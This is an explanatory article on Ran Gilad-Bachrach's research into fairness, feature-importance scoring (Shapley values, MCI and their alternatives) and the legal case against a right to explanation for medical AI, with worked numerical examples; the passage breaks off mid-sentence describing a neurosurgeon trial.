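# Ran Gilad-Bachrach on fairness, ethics and safety of machine learning in medicine

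## Gilad-Bachrach's laboratory and its aims for medical AI

Ran Gilad-Bachrach is an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Tel Aviv University who works on machine learning for health. He earned a doctorate in mathematics and computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, founded a machine learning research group at Intel, and then worked at Microsoft, first on the Bing search engine and later in Microsoft Research. He joined Tel Aviv University in 2019. According to *Prof. Bachrach Ran Gilad*, a profile from Ramot, the university's technology transfer company, he heads the Machine Learning for Health and Well-Being (MLwell) laboratory and holds a visiting post at Microsoft.

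Much of medical machine learning consists of prediction models, which learn from past cases to estimate an outcome such as a patient's risk of stroke. A model that is accurate in the hospital that built it can still have problems. It may be impossible to tell a patient why her score is high. The model may do badly in another hospital, or for kinds of patients who were rare among the past cases, and it usually needs records that people would rather keep private. Gilad-Bachrach and his co-authors have worked on several of these problems, using mathematical proofs, legal analysis and studies of health data. They have written a good deal about explanation, but little that measures whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients.

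### Four requirements for personalized medicine

According to Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Ran Gilad-Bachrach*, the laboratory envisions technology that allows "everyone and everywhere access to personalized medicine and precision psychology". Personalized medicine means care fitted to the individual patient, whereas ordinary practice relies on what works on average. The laboratory wants it to be effective and affordable, and to respect privacy, other ethical requirements, and the "biological, cultural and behavioral differences between people". The statement includes no thresholds or tests, but each requirement has a fairly clear meaning for a prediction model.

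An effective model estimates the outcome for new patients well enough to improve somebody's decision. To check this, researchers validate models, which means testing them on cases not used in training, ideally from another place or time.

Respecting differences between people depends partly on a model's inputs. A slow walk may be a warning sign in one person and a lifelong habit in another. A model can tell the two apart only if it has a feature (an input such as age or the activity of a gene) that captures the difference, and enough past cases from both kinds of person.

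Privacy limits how the model gets its data. If a hospital sends records to an outside company's server to get a prediction, the company can read them unless the hospital uses encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it. Gilad-Bachrach has helped develop such methods, and his Microsoft page names health and education as fields where privacy is "of great concern". The "other ethical requirements" are unspecified, but could include a duty to explain predictions.

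The affordability of medical AI depends on its input data as much as on its computing. A model that needs a brain scan from every patient will not reach everyone everywhere. Two of the laboratory's studies use much cheaper data. One looks for signs of an impending stroke in internet searches, and the other detects walking with a wrist-worn sensor.

These aims can conflict. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou et al., 2024), a review of fairness in health models, gives an example. Adding calibrated random noise during training can protect patients' privacy, because the finished model then reveals little about any single record. But the noise hides unusual cases most, which makes them hard to learn from, so the model loses more accuracy for minority groups. A laboratory that meets its privacy requirement this way could therefore undermine its aim of respecting differences.

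### Access and fit, compared with group fairness

The four requirements treat fairness as access to the technology and fit to the individual patient. Most research on fairness in machine learning instead concerns group fairness, the requirement that a model work comparably well for different groups of patients by a stated measure. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. A cheap, widely available model with many personal inputs might still miss more strokes in women than in men, and this would go unnoticed until someone compared the miss rates. A model that performs identically in every group might cost too much for most hospitals.

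Two measures come up often. In the notation used here, $Y=1$ means the patient has a stroke, $D=1$ means the model flags the patient as high-risk, $R$ is the model's risk estimate, and $A$ is the patient's group.

Equal error rates mean that the share of strokes the model misses, $P(D=0\mid Y=1,A=a)$, is the same for every group $a$, and so is the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, $P(D=1\mid Y=0,A=a)$. Calibration within groups means that in each group, a fraction $r$ of the patients with estimated risk $r$ have a stroke, or $P(Y=1\mid R=r,A=a)=r$. If the model is calibrated, about 60 of 200 women with an estimated risk of 30% will have a stroke, and the same holds for men.

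Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients, of whom one in ten in each group has a stroke.

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Strokes | 90 | 10 |
| Strokes missed | 9 (10%) | 5 (50%) |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 81 (10%) | 9 (10%) |
| Flagged patients who have a stroke | 81 of 162 (50%) | 5 of 14 (36%) |

The model correctly classifies 896 of the 1,000 patients but misses half the strokes in the minority group. It is also poorly calibrated for that group. If it gives each flagged patient an estimated risk of 50%, the estimate is nearly right for all flagged patients together (86 of 176, or 49%) and right for the majority, but well off for the minority. The overall figures hide both failures because the minority group is small.

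Gao and colleagues explain that a model generally cannot satisfy both measures when the outcome is more common in one group than in another, as it is for many diseases. Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of the other have a stroke, and in both groups the model misses 10% of strokes and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. Then 69% of flagged patients in the first group have a stroke, compared with 50% in the second, so the same flag indicates a different risk in each group even though the error rates are equal. Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

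Both kinds of failure have occurred in real systems. Gao and colleagues cite models for reading chest X-rays whose error rates differed between groups. The models wrongly cleared patients more often in under-served groups, such as Hispanic women, which could delay their treatment. A commercial program for picking out patients who needed extra care had a calibration failure. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score and had to be sicker to get into the care program.

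Gilad-Bachrach's publications contain little of this kind of counting. No title in dblp's bibliography *Ran Gilad-Bachrach*, which runs to May 2024, mentions fairness between patient groups. Titles are weak evidence, since a study can report results by group without saying so in its title. Other researchers rarely assess fairness either. Gao and colleagues cite a review of machine learning studies that identify patients' conditions from electronic records, in which only 5% of the studies assessed fairness.

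### How to score a feature

His group has done more work on explanation, where the basic tool is feature importance, a score for how much a feature contributes to predicting an outcome. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) describe most such scores as calculated in two steps. The first step uses a value function, which measures how well a given set of features predicts the outcome. The second step turns the values of sets into scores for single features.

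Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, a paper Gilad-Bachrach co-wrote, define the value of a set of features $S$ as

$$\nu(S)=\min_{\hat y}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat y,Y)]-\min_{g\in G(S)}\mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X),Y)].$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong predictions, $X$ is the patient's features and $G(S)$ is the collection of predictors that use only the features in $S$. The first term is the average penalty for the best single prediction applied to every patient. The second is the average penalty for the best predictor in $G(S)$. The difference is how much knowing $S$ reduces the average penalty. It is zero when $S$ is empty, and adding a feature never lowers it, because the larger collection still includes every predictor that doesn't use the new feature.

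There are three usual ways to get from $\nu$ to a score for one feature $f$ out of the full set $F$. The simplest is the value of the feature alone, which geneticists often use when they scan a genome for links to a disease:

$$\nu(\{f\}).$$

Another is the loss when the feature is removed from the full set, which researchers call an ablation score:

$$\nu(F)-\nu(F\setminus\{f\}).$$

And there is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a shared cost:

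$$\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{f\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(\nu(S\cup\{f\})-\nu(S)\bigr).$$

The formula gives the average rise in value when $f$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The fraction is the share of those orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $f$. SHAP, a common method for explaining individual predictions, is based on this average.

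Suppose a stroke model has two features, age and blood pressure. Age alone has a value of 0.3, blood pressure alone 0.2, and the two together 0.4. The joint value is less than the sum because older people tend to have higher blood pressure, so the features carry some of the same information. Scoring each feature alone gives age 0.3 and blood pressure 0.2. Scoring each by the value lost when it is removed gives 0.2 and 0.1. The Shapley value averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second, so age gets 0.25, the average of 0.3 and 0.2, and blood pressure gets 0.15, the average of 0.2 and 0.1.

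Only the Shapley scores add up to 0.4. Scoring each feature alone counts the shared information twice, and scoring by removal gives neither feature credit for it. The main technical dispute in this part of Gilad-Bachrach's work is how to handle shared information. It led him and his co-authors to a fourth score, Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), which scores a feature by its largest contribution to any set of other features.

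### What an explanation is about

The right score depends on the question. An explanation can be local, covering one case, or global, covering the whole population. It can also aim to explain the data, which means learning about the disease, or the model, which means learning how a particular program reaches its predictions. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the MCI paper, matches each of the four combinations with a typical person.

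A scientist wants a global explanation of the data. She trains a model to predict a disease from the activity of thousands of genes, then uses it to rank the genes and decide which to study in the laboratory. She uses the model only to learn about the disease, so she no longer needs it once she has the ranking.

An engineer wants a global explanation of the model. Before a hospital starts using a stroke model, he checks which features drive its predictions across all patients. If they depend mainly on the patient's ward code, he has probably found a bug.

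A user wants a local explanation of the model. The paper's example is a customer who was denied credit, but a patient with an unexpectedly high risk score and her doctor would likewise want to know which inputs raised it. Debates about a legal right to explanation mostly concern questions like this.

A patient wants a local explanation of the data. Catav and colleagues give the example of a CT scan, where the important features are the parts of the image that show a tumor. The patient wants to know where the tumor is, and the model is only a means of finding it.

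Harel and colleagues use a harder case for this last combination, asking which characteristic of John Doe is responsible for his stroke. Nobody can check the answer the way a radiologist can check whether a highlighted spot is a tumor, because that would require rerunning John Doe's life with, for example, lower blood pressure. Cause and effect in a single person is notoriously hard to estimate. When Harel and colleagues sorted the existing importance scores into the four combinations, they found none that belonged in this one.

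Explaining the data and explaining the model are easy to confuse because the same software often does both. Suppose two genes always rise and fall together. A model can predict the disease perfectly well from one of them and ignore the other. The engineer should be told that only one gene matters to his program, but the scientist should be told that both are equally informative. Otherwise, she may drop a gene from her experiments just because the model happened to learn to use the other one. The two kinds of explanation differ in how they define $G(S)$ in the value function. To explain a model, Catav and colleagues restrict $G(S)$ to versions of the trained model cut down to the features in $S$. To explain the data, they allow any predictor that uses those features.

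A feature's local and global scores can also differ. In an example from Harel and colleagues, carrying a lighter helps predict cancer across a population, because people who carry lighters tend to smoke. For a non-smoker who carries one, the same feature makes the prediction less accurate, so its local contribution is negative.

### The Initiative for Responsible AI in Medicine

Another university body, the Initiative for Responsible AI in Medicine, supports some of this research. It began in May 2023 to promote research and discussion across disciplines on what responsible medical AI should mean in theory and in practice. According to its *About Us* page, its fields include law, philosophy, psychology and computational linguistics as well as medicine and data science. Its 2026–27 program consists of an international webinar series on AI and identity and a study day planned for May 2027.

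Oren Asman, a lawyer on the senior faculty of the university's nursing science department, heads the initiative. At its first national conference in May 2025, he presented its vision and described two years of building a community, supporting research and strengthening ties with industry, government and the health system (Responsible AI in Medicine Initiative, 2025).

Tel Aviv University's *The Initiative's Team* lists Gilad-Bachrach as one of six members of the scientific committee, or executive board. He therefore helps run the initiative, but its public statements are not necessarily his own.

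The closest link in research is Nimrod Harel, a student and the first author of the paper on inconsistencies. He held one of the initiative's scholarships in 2023–24 for a doctorate that Gilad-Bachrach supervises jointly with Uri Obolski of the university's School of Public Health. In the Initiative for Responsible AI in Medicine's *Scholarship Awardees 2023-24*, Harel describes a theoretical half, on what explanations of AI models can and cannot provide, and a practical half, which uses causal and statistical methods to study the risks of inducing labor in women who choose it. Another scholarship that year went to Chen Schiff Sacharen, who works on MCI under Noam Shomron, a co-author of the 2021 paper.

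Harel also spoke at the 2025 conference, on calibration in large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. According to the Responsible AI in Medicine Initiative's *AI Tools as a “Second Opinion” in Medicine* (2025), he said that the confidence these models report often fails to match how frequently they are right. He proposed asking a model the same question repeatedly, with irrelevant information added, and comparing the level of agreement among its answers with the confidence it first reported. This method tests calibration across all of a model's answers. The summary of the lecture does not mention repeating the comparison for separate groups of patients, which would be needed to test calibration within each group.

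## What mathematics shows about feature importance in disease data

Shapley values can make a cause of disease look less important because researchers measured it in several ways. Gilad-Bachrach and his co-authors described this fault in 2020 and proposed another score, MCI, to fix it. In 2022, he and different co-authors proved limits that affect both scores.

### Duplicated features

Catav and colleagues demonstrate the fault with three features, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. Each is present in half of all patients, independently of the others. The outcome is

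$$y=f_1\wedge(f_2\vee f_3),$$

so a patient has the disease if she has $f_1$ and at least one of the other two. The value of a set of features is its mutual information with the outcome, meaning the number of bits by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the disease.

| Known features | Value in bits |
|---|---|
| $f_2$ alone, or $f_3$ alone | 0.05 |
| $f_2$ and $f_3$ | 0.20 |
| $f_1$ alone | 0.55 |
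| $f_1$ and one of the others | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.95 |

Averaging over every order of adding the features gives $f_1$ a Shapley value of 0.65 and the other two 0.15 each. Catav and colleagues then add three exact copies of $f_1$. In any order, only the first of the four identical features can add anything, so each one's average drops to 0.15. The values of $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 because they now come after $f_1$ or a copy of it more often, and they contribute more once $f_1$ is known. As a result, $f_1$ ranks below both of them, even though nobody gets the disease without it.

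Real measurements are rarely exact copies of each other, but many are close. A scientist who suspects that a certain mechanism causes a disease may measure several proteins that the mechanism produces. If the proteins rise and fall together, the Shapley method divides the importance among them, so each protein scores lower than it would if she hadn't measured the others. Because of these low scores, she could dismiss a mechanism that does cause the disease.

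### The three axioms behind MCI

MCI replaces the average contribution with the largest one:

$$I_\nu(f)=\max_{S\subseteq F}\bigl(\nu(S\cup\{f\})-\nu(S)\bigr).$$

In the example, $f_1$ adds most when $f_2$ and $f_3$ are already known, so it scores $0.95-0.20=0.75$. Likewise, $f_2$ adds most when the other two are known, so it scores $0.95-0.70=0.25$, and $f_3$ scores the same. Adding copies of $f_1$ changes none of these scores, and each copy also scores 0.75.

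Catav and colleagues derive the formula from three axioms. The marginal contribution axiom requires a feature's score to be at least the value lost by removing it from the full set. Under the elimination axiom, removing other features can never raise a feature's score. The minimalism axiom requires the scores to be the smallest that satisfy the first two.

To see why these axioms lead to a maximum, suppose $f$ makes its largest contribution to a set $S$. If we delete every feature except $f$ and those in $S$, removing $f$ loses exactly that contribution, so the first axiom requires a score at least that high. The elimination axiom then prevents the score in the full data from being lower. Every acceptable score is therefore at least the maximum. The maximum satisfies both axioms, so minimalism selects it.

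The argument depends mostly on the elimination axiom, which rules out Shapley values because deleting the three copies raises the score of $f_1$ from 0.15 to 0.65. The axiom makes sense for a scientist listing leads, because a gene that predicts a disease is still a lead after she measures another one. It makes much less sense for a hospital deciding which blood tests to pay for, because the hospital would want the second of two identical tests to score zero. Catav and colleagues advise against using scores of this kind to select features.

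MCI scores also don't sum to the amount of information the features provide together. The three scores in the example total 1.25 bits, but the features together provide only 0.95, so an MCI score can't be read as a share of the explanation. The calculation does identify the set of features with which each feature contributes most, which can help a scientist choose which combinations to study.

### Tests on genes and patient records

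Catav and colleagues tested four importance scores on gene activity data from 571 patients with one of four subtypes of breast cancer. They used 50 of the 17,814 genes in the data, 10 with a known link to breast cancer and 40 chosen at random. They measured the value of a set of genes by how well a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicted the subtype from those genes alone.

A good score should put the 10 known genes at the top. To test stability, the researchers added three copies of the gene each score had ranked first and measured how much the ranking changed. In the table, a quality of 1 is perfect and a change of 0 means the ranking stayed the same.

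| Score | Quality, top 3 | Quality, top 10 | Quality, all 50 | Change, top 3 | Change, top 10 | Change, all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Each gene alone | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loss on removal | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

MCI did better than the Shapley value on both counts. After the duplication, BCL11A fell from first place in the Shapley ranking, and the third-ranked gene replaced it.

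Scoring each gene alone did about as well as MCI. MCI was ahead only in the top 20, by 0.88 to 0.82, and the single-gene ranking is also stable because a copy of one gene can't affect another gene's score. Catav and colleagues infer that these genes had no strong joint effects that logistic regression could detect. When each feature contributes less as others are added, its largest contribution is the one it makes alone, so MCI equals the single-gene score. The experiment is good evidence for preferring MCI to Shapley values when ranking genes, but it gives little reason to prefer MCI to single-gene scoring, which geneticists already use and which takes much less computation.

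The 2021 version of the paper includes a simulation where the quick method of scoring each feature alone fails. Catav and colleagues made the outcome the sign of the product of three random numbers, so that no single number predicts it. Single-feature scores were zero for every feature, while MCI and Shapley values correctly identified the three that mattered. When the data also included two noisy versions of the first number, MCI was the only method under which the first number's score did not fall.

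Another simulation used the outcome $3A+2B+C$, with twelve noisy measurements of $A$, four of $B$ and one of $C$. The Shapley values reversed the true order, ranking $C$ first and $A$ last. MCI and single-feature scores both got the order right.

The paper also combines the 10 known breast cancer genes with each of five random sets of 40 other genes. The average disagreement between the resulting rankings of the known genes was 0.03 for MCI and 0.23 for Shapley values, where 0 means identical rankings.

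In the last experiment, Catav and colleagues used the records of 7,889 patients hospitalized with a bloodstream infection to predict who would die. They compared the importance of the red blood cell count with and without five related blood measurements, such as hemoglobin. Including the related measurements raised the count's MCI score by 32% and lowered its Shapley value by 46%. The experiment shows how much each score depends on the choice of features, but it can't show which score is right because nobody knows the true importance of the red cell count in these deaths.

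### Scores for one patient and for a population

These experiments all concern global scores, but a doctor may also want a local score for her patient. Harel and colleagues proved that no score can satisfy MCI's three axioms and also have the natural property that global importance is the average of local importance. This result, their first theorem, assumes that the value of a set of features for the population is the average of its values for individual patients.

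Suppose a disease has two signs, fever and rash, and two equally common types of patient. In type A, either sign alone has a value of 1 and the second adds nothing. In type B, neither sign has any value alone, but together they have a value of 1.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of fever alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value of rash alone | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value of both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
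| MCI score of fever | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average of the two local MCI scores is 1, but the global score is 0.5. Fever contributes most to A's prediction when it is added first and to B's when it is added second. The global score has to use the same set of other features for everybody, so it can't reach both maximums. The full proof also covers local scores that aren't assumed to be MCI. It uses a population of one patient, for whom the local and global scores must be equal.

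Harel and colleagues motivate the consistency requirement with a loan model that treats age as crucial overall but irrelevant to every individual borrower. MCI can't produce quite that inconsistency. The largest average contribution is never greater than the average of the largest contributions, so if a feature has a positive global score, at least one person has a positive local score. In a mixed population, though, the global MCI score can understate the importance of a feature that matters a great deal to each patient but in different combinations with other features.

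Shapley values avoid the inconsistency because they are linear, so averaging the values and then scoring gives the same result as averaging the scores. Fever gets 0.5 for A, for B and for the population. Shapley values still have the duplication fault, and common practice gives up some of the benefit of linearity. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) explains that users typically get a global score by averaging the absolute values of the local scores. A feature that raises one patient's estimated risk by 0.2 and lowers another's by 0.2 then scores 0.2 overall, although its plain average is zero.

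### Two perfect models that disagree

Harel and colleagues propose that if a model predicts the outcome perfectly, a feature should have the same importance in the model as in the data. They prove in their second theorem that this requirement conflicts with basic properties of SHAP.

Suppose the data include height in centimeters and height in inches, and height alone determines the outcome. One perfect model uses only the centimeters and another uses only the inches. Under SHAP, a feature that never affects a model's output has zero importance in that model, so inches score zero in the first model and centimeters score zero in the second. If a feature's score in each model must match its score in the data, both features also score zero in the data. But SHAP requires at least one feature in any valuable set to have a nonzero score, so two zeros would mean that height has no value, which contradicts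 the assumption that it determines the outcome.

Ordinary statistical software can produce this disagreement. Lasso and ridge regression both fit a weighted sum of the features while penalizing large weights. If the two identical features need a total weight of 2, the lasso penalty is 2 whether one feature carries all the weight or they share it equally, and the usual lasso algorithms tend to put it all on one. The ridge penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 if one feature carries all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so ridge splits it evenly. The two models can make identical predictions but give the features different importance scores.

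Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a closely related result for features that are correlated without being identical. They show that no ranking can at once reflect the model it describes, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order, because retraining can produce equally good models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 trained models and reporting ties. This gives interchangeable features equal scores, as a scientist would want, but the features still divide the credit between them, so the duplication fault remains.

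Auditors sometimes use SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic such as race. Caraker and colleagues also conclude that if the stand-in is correlated with another feature, the audit's result can change when the model is retrained. Gilad-Bachrach's papers on importance scores don't examine this use or compare groups of patients.

### Smoking, gum and earaches

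Even a stable score can mislead a scientist about causes. Harel and colleagues imagine that smoking causes cancer and leads people to chew gum, and that doctors recommend gum for earaches. A researcher who wants to predict cancer has data on gum and earaches but not smoking.

In an example with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 people smoke and 200 have earaches, independently of each other. People chew gum if they smoke, have an earache, or both. Cancer develops in 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers.

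| | People | Smokers | Cancer risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum, no earache | 160 | 160 | 10% |
| Gum and earache | 200 | 40 | 2.8% |
| No gum | 640 | 0 | 1% |

Earache alone does not help predict cancer, because the risk is 2.8% with or without one. Chewing gum is predictive on its own, since many gum chewers smoke. Earache becomes useful when the model has both features, because a gum chewer with no earache must be a smoker, whereas one with an earache probably chews gum because of the earache. The model correctly lowers its risk estimate for gum chewers with earaches, but a researcher who interpreted its importance scores as biological effects might conclude that earaches protect against cancer.

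Statisticians call gum a collider because two causal arrows point to it. The example is a problem for MCI in particular, because MCI takes the largest contribution over all sets of features to avoid missing those that matter only in combination, and earache contributes only in combination with gum. The value function $\nu$ measures how well features predict but not why, so no score computed from $\nu$ alone can reliably separate a real joint effect from a collider. Resolving such cases takes additional information about the causal mechanisms, according to *Mathematical foundations of xAI and their applications to personalized medicine and public health*, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach's description of their joint project.

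In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) reach a similar conclusion about Shapley values. They find that colliders can create spurious associations with as few as two features, and argue that importance scores need causal context before scientists can use them for discovery.

### Alternatives to MCI

In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2023), Janssen, Guan and Robeva object that MCI assigns importance to features that have no causal connection to the outcome. They propose a "blood relation" axiom, under which a feature has positive importance only if it causes the outcome, results from it, or shares a common cause with it. Gum chewing meets this condition for cancer because smoking causes both, but earache doesn't.

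This axiom contradicts MCI's marginal contribution axiom. Removing earache from a model that also has gum makes the predictions worse, so marginal contribution requires a positive score for earache, while blood relation requires zero. Janssen and colleagues keep the elimination axiom and drop marginal contribution. Harel and colleagues had already written that theirs was not the only possible set of properties.

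The new score, UMFI, first removes from the other features everything they share with the feature of interest, then measures how much that feature improves the prediction. In the earache example, only the part of gum due to smoking remains after this step, and earache adds nothing to it. Janssen and colleagues prove that UMFI satisfies their axioms if the data follow a multivariate normal distribution and the statistical associations faithfully reflect the causal structure. In a simulation based on the gum example, MCI gave more than half of the total importance to two features unrelated to the outcome, while UMFI gave them roughly none.

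They also repeated the breast cancer test after shuffling the values of the 40 random genes among the patients to destroy any link with the disease. MCI still gave all 40 a nonzero score, while one version of UMFI correctly gave zero to 39 of them and another to 31. MCI's failure here has more to do with noise than with causes, because it takes the largest of many estimates, and with few patients some estimates will be above zero by chance.

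Catav and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the sample grows. But for scores based on classification errors, their formula requires more than 11,000 patients to guarantee with 95% confidence that 50 scores are all within 0.1 of the truth. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case, but the gene data had only 571 patients.

UMFI is also much faster. In an hour on the same computer, Janssen and colleagues could score 19 features with exact MCI, 130 with a shortcut that considers only small sets, and 3,000 to 4,000 with UMFI. However, UMFI's scores varied more from run to run, and on a hydrology dataset with more shared information, its stripping step did not remove all the dependence between features.

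Work from 2025 and 2026 increasingly treats the choice of score as dependent on its purpose. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that information shared by correlated measurements is redundant for someone choosing what to measure, but that someone interpreting a prediction may want to credit every measurement that carries it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise holds that whether a correlation distorts a score depends on the objective. *MCIR* (2026) presents a score that, unlike MCI, gives zero to a feature that adds nothing beyond the features correlated with it.

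In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) score each feature by its smallest contribution, where MCI uses its largest, to find features that researchers can drop. In their example, $X_1$ causes $X_2$, which causes $X_3$, which causes the outcome. In a disease, the three features might be a gene, a protein and damage to an organ. Each step adds random variation, and the value of a set of features is how much of the variation in the outcome it explains. Their figures for what each feature adds in each order can also be used to calculate the MCI scores and the scores for the causal order alone.

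| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution (MCI) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average contribution (Shapley) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Smallest contribution (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution in causal order | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A doctor who can measure the organ damage needs neither of the other two features to predict the outcome, so MinShap's scores suit that purpose. They are a poor guide for a scientist looking for the origin of the disease, because MinShap discards the gene. MCI keeps the gene but ranks it last. The method in the final row credits each feature with the variation that enters at its own step, but calculating these scores requires knowing the order of the chain.

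van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, propose a score of this kind, the asymmetric Shapley value, which averages only over orders consistent with what researchers already know about the causes. They offer it as a replacement for the common practice of judging genetic data by how much they improve a model that already includes the usual clinical variables.

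## What legal analysis shows about explanations for people affected by AI

The importance scores in the previous section mainly serve scientists and engineers. Lawmakers care more about the people affected by a decision, such as a patient whom a program ranked too low to receive extra care. Many favor a right to explanation, which legally entitles people to learn why an automated system made a decision about them. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue that this right could sometimes do people more harm than good.

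Gilad-Bachrach and two legal scholars at Tel Aviv University, Hofit Wasserman Rozen and Niva Elkin-Koren, expanded the argument in *Lost in Translation* (2024), a law journal article that they had circulated as a manuscript in 2023. Both papers concern AI decisions in general. Medical diagnosis appears in a list of examples alongside college admissions, policing, welfare and credit, and the main medical material is a discussion of informed consent. The three authors mainly criticize explanations given to end users, the people who use an AI output or are affected by it, but accept that the same techniques help developers find faults.

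### Why the law asks for reasons

Lawyers use the term "reason-giving" for both explanations and justifications. In an example from *Lost in Translation*, a company explains layoffs by saying that it no longer needs the workers, and justifies the layoffs by adding that a recession has cut demand for its services. The article surveys legal settings where reasons are expected, from court rulings to contracts and medical consent, and finds four purposes for giving them.

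One purpose of giving reasons is to make the decision better and more just. An official who has to write down her reasons works more slowly and considers objections, and she may discover that she can't defend the decision she favored. She would also find it hard to write down a prejudiced reason.

Another reason to explain decisions is due process, the principle that nobody should lose an important right without notice and a hearing. If a health insurer gives written reasons for refusing to pay for an operation, the patient knows what to dispute and can judge whether an appeal is worth the expense. A judge reviewing the refusal can also examine those reasons.

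Giving reasons also respects human agency. It treats the patient as someone who can weigh arguments and disagree, even where she has no right of appeal. The official's agency matters too, because acting for reasons is part of being a responsible person.

Finally, giving reasons strengthens the decision-maker's authority. People accept a decision more readily when they see grounds for it, and published reasons guide others in later cases.

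*Lost in Translation* sorts these purposes by stakeholder. Better decisions relate to the decision-maker, while due process and respect for agency protect the person affected. Authority serves what the article calls the ecosystem, which includes the general public, lawyers advising their clients, and lower courts that follow precedent.

The authors think that giving reasons works mainly by restraining human judgment, and they use juries as evidence. They suggest that the law lets juries decide grave matters without giving reasons because long deliberation and the need for unanimity already restrain the jurors. This inference is a little quick, since the article mentions other possible causes. A jury settles a single case and is not meant to set rules for later ones, and jurors may agree on a verdict for different reasons. Still, much of the argument that follows depends on the point about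 restraint.

### What changes when a model decides

A method such as SHAP explains a model's estimate of a patient's risk after the model has calculated it, so the explanation can't improve the estimate. Officials who must explain their decisions make better ones partly because they worry about their colleagues' opinion or an embarrassing appeal, and these pressures don't affect a model. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations of AI largely fail to produce better decisions.

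Their due process objection is that the usual tools don't produce what a lawyer would call an explanation. SHAP and similar methods give a clue about which inputs mattered, and an expert then has to investigate the cause. The paper reprints SHAP charts from a model that estimates people's biological age. Few patients could understand them, and some people struggle even with a bar chart. Someone would have to explain the charts, and the patient would have to trust that person. This objection is weaker in medicine than in lending, because doctors already explain technical results to patients as part of their job.

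However, a translator can't make an unreliable explanation reliable. The organization that made the decision usually supplies the explanation too. It often has several to choose from and may prefer the one that is hardest to challenge. Several explanations can easily arise without any dishonesty, since Harel and colleagues proved that two perfect models can assign different importance to the same features.

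In discussing human agency, the papers note that a machine doesn't acknowledge anybody, so it is unclear how its output could express respect. One possible reply is that the hospital shows respect by choosing to tell patients how it uses the software. The papers leave the philosophical question open as outside their scope, and human agency is the least developed part of their case.

### Authority without the other safeguards

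Explanations of AI seem able to strengthen authority, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider dangerous. When human officials give reasons for their decisions, they gain people's trust but also come under pressure to deserve it. An AI explanation can increase trust without that pressure. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a study in which Bubeck and colleagues found GPT-4 good at producing coherent explanations even for wrong answers. They also cite evidence that people comply more readily with a computer's request when it comes with an empty justification.

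They fear that research is moving in the same direction, and they assume that a trend found in a 2017 survey has continued. The survey, by Nunes and Jannach, found that work on explanations meant to show how a system functions had leveled off or declined, while work on increasing users' trust and persuading them had grown.

Explanations affect clinicians' trust less uniformly than the argument suggests. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which clear, clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or lowered it. The danger is therefore greatest with explanations that read well, which language models are especially good at writing.

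An explanation can also conceal discrimination. *Lost in Translation* cites work by Dimanov and colleagues, who altered models, with little loss of accuracy, so that several feature importance methods no longer revealed their use of a sensitive feature. A hospital's model could likewise rely on ethnicity while its explanations gave ethnicity almost no importance, which would falsely reassure a patient who read them. Comparing miss rates between ethnic groups could still expose a difference, because that comparison uses the model's predictions, not its explanations. The legal papers discuss discrimination but don't make this comparison for any medical model.

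### When a doctor makes the decision

The argument about better decisions assumes that a machine has replaced the human decision-maker. In a hospital, a doctor often still makes the decision, and reasons might influence her. *Lost in Translation* accepts that explanations may affect developers, auditors and others involved with a model, but says this needs evidence.

Doctors need help resisting bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

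One trial measured what explanations add to a doctor's accuracy. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction plus a map of the image areas that influenced it.

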